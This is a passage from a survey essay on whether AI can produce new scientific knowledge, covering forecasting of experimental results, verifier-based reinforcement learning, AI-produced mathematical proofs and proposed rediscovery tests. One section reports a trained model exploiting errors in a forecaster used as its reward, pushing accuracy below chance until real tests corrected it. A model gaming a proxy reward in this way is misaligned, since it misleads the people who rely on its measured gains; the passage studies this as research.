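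These models could often state what their training had only implied, although Lee argued that training gives models hunches they cannot put into words. The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and GPT-4 did better on every task Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. The hidden facts were also simple, and the cities the model had to identify, such as Paris, were ones it already knew.

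### Forecasting results in neuroscience and other natural sciences

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether people and language models could tell real findings from altered ones. Their benchmark, BrainBench, contains 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a substantially different result, keeping the rest coherent. People read both versions and chose the one they thought was the original. For language models, Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version (e raised to the power of the average loss per token) and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

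Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. When Luo and colleagues counted only answers from people in the top fifth of self-reported expertise on the item, human accuracy rose to 66.2%. Models with seven billion weights did about as well as much larger ones. The rank correlation between item difficulty for people and for models was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

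Leakage could have produced these scores, so Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints, than on later ones. The altered sentences might have sounded odd, but the models did much worse when they received those sentences alone, so they also used the background and methods. However, researchers already know the result when they write the opening of an abstract and may hint at it there, so BrainBench is probably easier than forecasting an experiment before anyone has run it.

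*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text also did very well on BrainBench. Evidently, a model can learn which methods go with which results without processing text in the order people read it. High scores are therefore less likely to require anything like a neuroscientist's reasoning, but the patterns the models learn are still about experiments, and the models apply them to findings that were not in their training data.

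Performance was much lower when models had to do more than choose between two abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Experts described each experiment but left out its outcome. Some questions were multiple-choice, while others required an explanation or a number. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Background knowledge selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background the models generated themselves often lowered it.

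The experts were far better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, however, models were more often right when the gap between the two perplexities was large. Models' probabilities may therefore contain a usable signal of confidence that is missing from the ratings they give when asked. Forecasts that are right a quarter of the time, with no reliable indication of which ones, are of little use to a scientist deciding which experiments to skip.

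### Forecasting AI experiments

Experiments on AI systems are convenient for this research because computers can run them and score the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. A model had to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the source paper. Every one of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after the knowledge cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

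Without special training, GPT-4.1 got about half the pairs of ideas right. An answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and with a program that searched earlier papers, it got 77% right. Fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's own written reasoning did not improve its accuracy. The recorded outcomes supplied something that the model had not learned from ordinary text, or at least could not use.

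Wen and colleagues also had five experts judge each of 45 pairs about language models. The fine-tuned system got 64.4% right (29 pairs), and the experts' majority vote got 48.9% (22 pairs). The seven-pair difference is suggestive but could easily shrink in a larger test. On unpublished projects, which no training data could have contained, the system scored 63.6%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat leading general-purpose ones at a similar task.

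Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. Language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Half of the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, though many had the opposite effect. Five models read the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and forecast the new score. Bansal and colleagues ran the experiments themselves, so no existing text contained the outcomes, and they could analyse 269 of the experiments.

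| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² measures how closely the forecasts follow a straight line when plotted against the true changes. The line's slope would be 1 if the forecasts were the right size, but it was below 1 for all five models, which means they underestimated large effects. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea a forecaster ranks highest captures √R² of the best idea's advantage over the average one, or 70% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the proposals meant to do harm may have been easy to spot, which would inflate the accuracy figures for direction. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, with Opus 5.5's R² ranging from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on detecting toxic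 comments.

More reasoning improved the forecasts of the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, with the same weights and prompt. The extra accuracy came from computation on information the model already had, which the data processing inequality allows.

### What people do not write down

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne doubt that text captures enough of what scientists know. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), they argue that new knowledge first takes shape in conversation within small groups of experts. Collins once sent some of the physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked why they would not follow it up. They had never heard of the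 author or the journal, and they recognised the paper's style as that of a familiar kind of crank. Such judgements rest on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working together and seldom write down.

Their clearest example is an early type of gas laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group mounted it upside down just above the electrode, often without knowing why. This kept the connection short and its inductance low, so it offered little resistance to a sudden change in current. The diagrams did not show the need for a short connection, but a reader who knew enough about fast electrical pulses might have worked it out. If a practice leaves no trace in any text and cannot be inferred from the texts, the data processing inequality implies that a model trained only on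 text cannot learn it.

Models can learn some judgement about sources from text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that agreed with their other training data than from those that contradicted it. This tendency would help a model dismiss most cranks, but it might also lead the model to dismiss a correct idea that the literature does not yet support, which is what worries Collins and Thorne.

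Collins and Thorne also tested models on a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three boxes contains a car and the others contain goats. A contestant picks a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer a goat. A survivor who does should keep the first box, which contains a goat two times in three. In April 2025, the answers from all 20 models tested recommended switching, and none of their answers took this possible preference into account. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne analysed did consider it.

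The contrast is striking, but the test was small and the puzzle does not specify which prize the contestant wants. Collins and Thorne excluded four of the 14 human replies, including two that gave no explanation. They expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, and would attribute that to online discussion of it. Researchers could find out whether models have learned to reason better by testing each new generation on puzzles invented after its training ended, since a correct answer to this one could not settle the question.

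Bansal and colleagues' experiments meet that condition, and the best models' forecasts were well above chance. This contradicts Collins and Thorne's conclusion that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions, at least if a new experiment in a familiar field counts as a new kind of question. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which experts agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Adjusting a program to raise its score arguably falls under that exception. The *SciPredict* results fit their view better, because the experts had a sense of which results they could predict and the models did not.

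Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that language models still depend on human knowledge, which now enters through the training text instead of hand-written rules. The "bitter lesson" is Sutton's claim that methods which exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge, and language models seem to support it. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, from any position, but somebody has to write each useful text. Rogers thinks synthetic text does not remove this dependence on people because the model that generates it learned from them.

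Rogers also stresses that language has a long tail, with a few very common patterns and a vast number of rare ones. More data therefore keeps improving coverage of ordinary cases but leaves unknown gaps elsewhere. The large differences between tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study are consistent with such gaps but do not prove that rarity caused the differences.

Rogers is largely right about where the data come from, but that doesn't mean people determined everything the data contain. Researchers wrote the papers that Wen and colleagues used for their 6,000 training pairs, but they could not choose which idea would perform better in the experiments. Rogers argues that dependence on people is unavoidable, but she limits this claim to subjects in which human knowledge, rather than only physics or logic, is a large part of what the model has to represent.

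### Adding new results

A model can also receive experimental results that are not in its training text. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 records of AI experiments that had used about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the effects of changes it had not seen. Across five kinds of experiment, the average rank correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.506 when the model relied on its training alone and 0.774 when its context included records of earlier experiments of the same kind.

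This is relevant to the outcome claim because the weights stayed fixed and the improvement came from results in the context. Wang and colleagues compared the model given records with the same model given none, which is a weaker control than shuffling the results. But the records improved the forecasts far more than extra reasoning did. In one set of experiments, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.892. Of 13 models tested on that set, the weakest with records made better forecasts than the strongest without them.

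The model also needed what it had learned from text. It outperformed two standard statistical methods that received the same records. One of them, which averages the outcomes of similar past experiments, predicted that a variant of a training method called Muon would improve a small language model, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The small model already used Muon, and the variant made its score worse by 0.036, close to the drop of 0.035 that Claude Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

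In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) then used such forecasts in place of experiments. They trained a model with 27 billion weights to propose improvements to other language models. Testing one proposal could take about 45 hours on a specialised chip. At that rate, testing all 25,600 proposals from a typical training run would take more than a million hours. GPT-6 Sol forecast the benefit of each proposal from 100 real records, and the forecast served as the reward.

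The forecasts became worse during training. GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at first but only 37% by the end, which is worse than chance. Reinforcement learning had favoured the proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. When Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to GPT-6 Sol's context, its accuracy was still 61% at the end. After about 100 such runs, the trained model's proposals brought larger average gains than GPT-6 Sol's own.

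One mistaken forecast had an especially large effect. GPT-6 Sol expected that changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, in a particular way would improve a small language model called NanoChat, but the change made it worse. Without new results, the share of NanoChat proposals that used this change grew from 30% to 79%. In the version with real tests, the first round of results exposed the error and the share fell to 8%.

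## Mathematics: training on answers that a computer checks

An exact check is a more reliable reward than another model's forecasts. In mathematics, a program can compare an answer with the known result or check each step of a proof, and developers now use these checks to train models on a large scale. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

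### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

The model reads a problem x and writes an answer y. The verifier V then returns the reward

r = V(x, y),

which is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training changes the weights to raise the average reward. Nobody has to write a solution or judge one, but somebody has to supply the problems and, where the check is a comparison, the correct results.

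One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. Attempt i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the success receives an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would have at least one success in only 0.8% of such groups. This is why the method needs a pretrained model to start from, as Patel argued, and also why sceptics suspect that it cannot take the model far beyond that starting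 point.

A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. Formal proof checkers avoid this problem because they check every step.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write formal proofs this way, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). It writes them in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. At each step, Lean displays the available facts and the goals still to prove. The user enters a tactic, a command that might apply a known theorem or split a goal in two, and Lean either rejects it or updates the facts and goals.

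AlphaProof treats this as a single-player game in which each tactic subtracts one point from the score. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and five more tactics, only the longer branch counts, so the score from there is −5. This rewards splitting goals into parts of similar difficulty.

The training has several stages:

1. A network with 3 billion weights learns from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
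2. It learns to imitate about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics written by people.
3. A version of Google's Gemini language model translates about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations are wrong, but a mistranslated statement is still something that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.
4. A scheduling program picks a statement and asks at random for a proof or a disproof. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.
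5. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search like AlphaZero's tries the suggestions in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches.
6. If the search succeeds, the steps of the proof become training examples, and the program repeats the last three stages with the improved network. It discards failed attempts. AlphaProof's own proofs supply 90% of the examples in this phase, and Mathlib supplies the other 10%.

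Silver and Sutton write in their essay that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Hubert and colleagues count proof steps and problems instead, so the figures are not directly comparable. By either count, most of AlphaProof's practice in Lean came from its own attempts, though people wrote the original problems and the pretraining text.

When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof can continue to learn after this training ends. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler and more general ones. AlphaProof practises on them with the same loop while it keeps trying to solve the original. The solve rates below are for past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and past problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

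| Computing time per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days, far longer than contestants have. People translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

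AlphaProof's weights changed in response to what Lean accepted, and it then solved problems it had not practised on. This contradicts the outcome claim, at least for outcomes that a checker determines. It is weaker evidence about the concept claim because, as Hubert and colleagues point out, competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones.

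### The dispute over pass@k

In ordinary language models, similar training may do less than it seems to. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models from which their training started. They used a measure called pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt passes the check. To estimate it, they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

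pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.2, while pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

With one attempt, the trained models did much better than the base models. But as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 821 mathematics problems that the researchers kept out of training.

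| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 48%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model still solves six. Training can have this effect because it shifts probability towards approaches that have earned rewards and away from rarer ones, including some that would have worked on other problems.

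Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models find correct answers more efficiently without teaching them new ways to reason. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise performance at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

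The evidence that training adds little to a model's abilities is stronger than the evidence that it takes any away. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods on the same 821 problems, allowing up to 256 attempts at each. The trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the problems, and three of them did slightly better than the base model. On an easier benchmark, all six did.

Another difficulty is that a model can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning by the base model for five of the six they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing a set of software tests by luck is much harder. But one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct is partly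 lucky. It uses the right equation, then writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 for a sum and 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel out.

The result also depends on k, the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random symbols would include a correct solution. They consider up to 1,024 attempts realistic. With only ten attempts, the trained model solves problems that the base model doesn't.

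### Longer training, combined skills and easier first steps

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. To keep the model's range of answers from narrowing too quickly, they penalised it for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which they periodically replaced with a newer one. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model had failed in every attempt. On some mathematics benchmarks, though, performance at large k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The model tended to improve most on tasks where the base model had done worst.

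In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model could do beforehand by first teaching it invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then enabled it to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer ones, while next-token training on the same data did not. Once the model had learned to combine operations, it could also combine skills in a different task, provided it already had the separate skills. The sceptics are right that the individual operations came from earlier training, but the ability to chain them was new.

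*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, in which a model practises on easier problems before harder ones. The order could matter in GRPO because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, nearly every group of eight contains only failures. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in 20, about a third of the groups contain a success.

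AlphaProof's variants of a hard problem serve the same purpose, and its results do not fit the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Hubert and colleagues report that the final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more. The comparison is imperfect because guided search differs from independent attempts. AlphaProof also had tens of millions of problems and feedback from Lean after each tactic, while the models in Yue and colleagues' study mostly received a single correctness signal for a complete answer. The narrowing they measured therefore looks more like a weakness of particular training methods than a limit on learning from a verifier.

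### Model collapse

A system that trains on its own output can get worse, as Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original text in every generation greatly reduced the damage.

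Rare material disappears first. If a model produces a phrase in one passage out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand passages will lack it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Common material also becomes more uniform. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve, the standard fitting method shrinks the variance by 1% per generation on average, or by about 63% over 100 generations. Errors that one model introduces also become training data for the next.

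A verifier changes what the next model learns from. If the current model gives answer y the probability p(y), and only answers with r(y) = 1 survive, the new training data follow the distribution

q(y) = p(y) r(y) / Σ p(y′) r(y′),

where the sum covers all possible answers y′. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. Without the filter, 10,000 attempts give the next model about ten correct solutions and 9,990 wrong ones. With the filter, it receives only the ten correct ones. In mathematics, the verdicts follow from the axioms, so they are not new information in the sense of the data processing inequality. But they do supply the results of calculations that the model could not reliably perform by itself.

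The filter removes errors but doesn't protect variety. A rare but valid method can vanish from a finite sample just as a rare phrase can, which may partly explain why pass@256 fell during training. AlphaProof's steady 10% share of human proofs and its wide range of problems probably help prevent this. The filter also lets through any error that the check misses. If software tests overlook a certain kind of bug, for example, training can make that bug more common.

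### What people contributed to the proofs of 2026

During 2026, AI systems went from solving competition problems to solving problems that no person had solved. In August, OpenAI released ten new results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens used to find the solutions cost about $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean version of each argument.

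On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that asked for a full solution even if the problem was open. The average solution took about three hours' worth of computing. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, and the proofs build on theory developed by earlier mathematicians, but for most results nobody guided the argument.

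OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough and did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a reliable success rate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one. It also corrected 14 more, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

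One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and its extension to complex numbers contains detailed information about how the primes are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the function's zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains. The model needed more than one prompt to produce this proof.

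Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. Alpöge supplied much of the strategy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, suggesting the square root of X, a quantity in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial later steps and says he has not yet mastered the mathematics in some of them.

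The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both points the next day, after running several independent checking programs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

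Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so it is no longer credible that machine learning in mathematics is limited to what humans can do. It is less clear how much training with a verifier contributed, because neither company has published a comparison with its base model. But the difference between using an existing ability more reliably and gaining a new one matters less in very long proofs than in competition problems. If a proof needs 1,000 correct steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds. At 99.9% per step, more than a third succeed. Lean makes long proofs easier still, because the model can find a faulty step and retry it.

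The proof is weaker evidence that machine learning can produce new concepts. Stepanov's method and theta lifts both already existed, although nobody had combined them to prove the hypothesis. The rest of the argument may contain a new idea, but according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), researchers are still trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow.

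### Derivation or retrieval

A model's correct proof may have come from somebody else's work. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found them in existing papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, as saying that "open" on the site only meant that he did not know of a solution.

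In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model derived a result or retrieved it without acknowledging the source. Companies keep their training data private, and even if the data were searchable, a search could miss the same result in another language or formulation. Companies also update their models, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat. Without the full transcript, nobody can tell how much the user contributed, and unreported failures make the successes look more impressive. Mossel adds that a user may declare a result new because the model reported finding no earlier source, and if one exists, the error looks like the user's own.

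As a remedy, Mossel proposes publishing four things with any discovery credited to an AI system: the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model, and every prompt and response that led to the result. The data matter most, because finding a near-duplicate of the result in them would be strong evidence that the model retrieved it. No major commercial developer publishes its training data, though IBM has done so for its Granite models.

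Lean's certificate for the Riemann proof doesn't establish that the proof is original, since a copied proof would pass the same checks. The history of the problem is better evidence, because number theorists would almost certainly have heard of a complete proof if one had existed in some text. An overlooked paper is more plausible for the more obscure problems in the October release. A single proof can also involve both reasoning and plagiarism, which Mossel presents as competing accounts, since a model could take one important step from an uncited source and derive the rest.

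In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had put about 10,000 agents to work after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, a scholar collaborating with someone at Anthropic raised the possibility that OpenAI's model had used results he had not yet published. OpenAI denies this. Because those results were unpublished, even a perfect search of published work could not settle the dispute, though complete records of the model's data and prompts could.

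Mossel's view that nobody can refute claims about reasoning without full disclosure is too strict, because researchers can also test a model on problems that did not exist when its training ended. Mossel suggests a similar test, which compares how well models do on older and newer knowledge. The 2024 IMO was such a test for AlphaProof, since its developers translated the problems into Lean right after their release. Success on new competition problems rules out a memorised solution but not borrowed methods, because new problems often resemble old ones.

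### Proofs and physical facts

Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world still applies to these results. A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe nature. Newton's proof that an inverse-square force produces elliptical orbits is still valid, but the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than his theory predicts. Lean would accept the proof but could not detect this discrepancy.

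The Navier–Stokes result has the same limitation. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real water consists of molecules. A proof that a solution can break down therefore shows that the equations can stop describing a fluid usefully, not that the water in a pipe will ever reach infinite speed. Finding out what the water does instead requires a better theory and measurements to test it.

Verifiers are still useful in physics. A theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models proposes in Science 2.0 that verifiers check whether new theories are consistent and agree with existing measurements. Several theories of quantum gravity might pass, and only an observation for which they make different predictions could decide between them. The physicist would be most impressed by a numerical prediction that an AI system made before anyone had taken the data. A system would need many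 such tests to learn from the results as AlphaProof learned from Lean, and a physical measurement can take months, while a proof check often takes seconds.

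## Language models trained only on old text: the relativity test

Checking a new prediction in physics may take years, so researchers can test an AI system sooner by withholding a known discovery and seeing whether the system makes it again. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He said success would amount to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

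*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test that also covers other transformative discoveries, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The system can propose experiments, and the examiners tell it if one would have been impossible at the time. This would test whether the system can learn from outcomes as well as invent concepts.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) recommends Hassabis's test because either result would be informative. If AI systems can rediscover old theories but find no comparable new ones, the obstacle may lie in physics itself, because the remaining laws may be too complicated or too hard to test.

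### What a model would have to find

Newton treated gravity as a force that acts instantly across empty space. In Einstein's theory, matter curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through them. Its central equations are

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature, which depends on how gᵢₖ, the rule for measuring distances and times, varies from place to place. On the right, Tᵢₖ describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant.

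Examiners could ask a model for a number instead of judging how its answer looks. General relativity predicts that the sun bends starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). An incomplete argument that Einstein published in 1911 gives half that. Astronomers first measured the bending in 1919, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could have read the smaller prediction but not the right answer.

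### Zahavy's argument

Three weeks before Hassabis spoke, a researcher at his own company had argued that present language models could not invent general relativity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. If metal expands when it gets hot, a steel rail will be longer on a hot day.
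- Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results, such as measurements of rails at different temperatures.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result, such as a buckled rail, and proposes a case or a new rule that would explain it.

He then argues as follows:

1. Induction could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly.
2. Deduction could not have done so either, because it needs assumptions to start from.
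3. Einstein found his assumptions by abduction, which he carried out by imagining physical experiences such as falling.
4. Language models process words without any experience of what the words refer to, so they cannot take this step.

Newton's theory fit extremely well. It requires a body's resistance to acceleration and the pull of gravity on it to depend on mass in the same way, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury circles the sun about 415 times in a century, so the shift is about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or one part in 12 million of a full circle. Correcting it would barely lower the average error that a network is trained to reduce.

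Astronomers attributed the shift to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. This was a reasonable guess, since similar reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846. It was also an abduction by Peirce's definition, and a language model can easily propose an unseen planet. The dispute is therefore about a narrower ability than abduction in general, the ability to replace a rule that has worked for two centuries instead of adding another object that obeys it.

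Contradictions between theories can guide a learner even when its average error is small. The physics of 1911 contained one, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance while electric and magnetic effects spread through fields at the speed of light. Zahavy accepts that a model could find such inconsistencies in the literature, much as software finds bugs, but he points out that finding an inconsistency does not resolve it. Shalyt and colleagues suggest using contradictions in place of a training error. A system would propose temporary axioms, derive their consequences with symbolic mathematics software, and revise the axioms when the consequences conflict with data or with each other.

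Physicists have found new concepts this way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives examples from particle physics. One is the charm quark, which theorists introduced to make certain unwanted reactions cancel out in their equations, and which experimenters later found.

Zahavy also rejects the view, associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is the search for the shortest description of the data. He expects that a system following this principle would add Vulcan to Newton's theory, because curved geometry makes the description more complicated before it makes it simpler. Einstein's search supports this argument. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann nearly had the right equations, but they wrongly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law in weak fields. They published a clumsier theory, which took Einstein two more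 years to correct. But this shows only that the search is hard. Vulcan would need its own mass and orbit, whereas general relativity accounts for Mercury's shift without any new adjustable number, so a system that searched far enough could still select general relativity.

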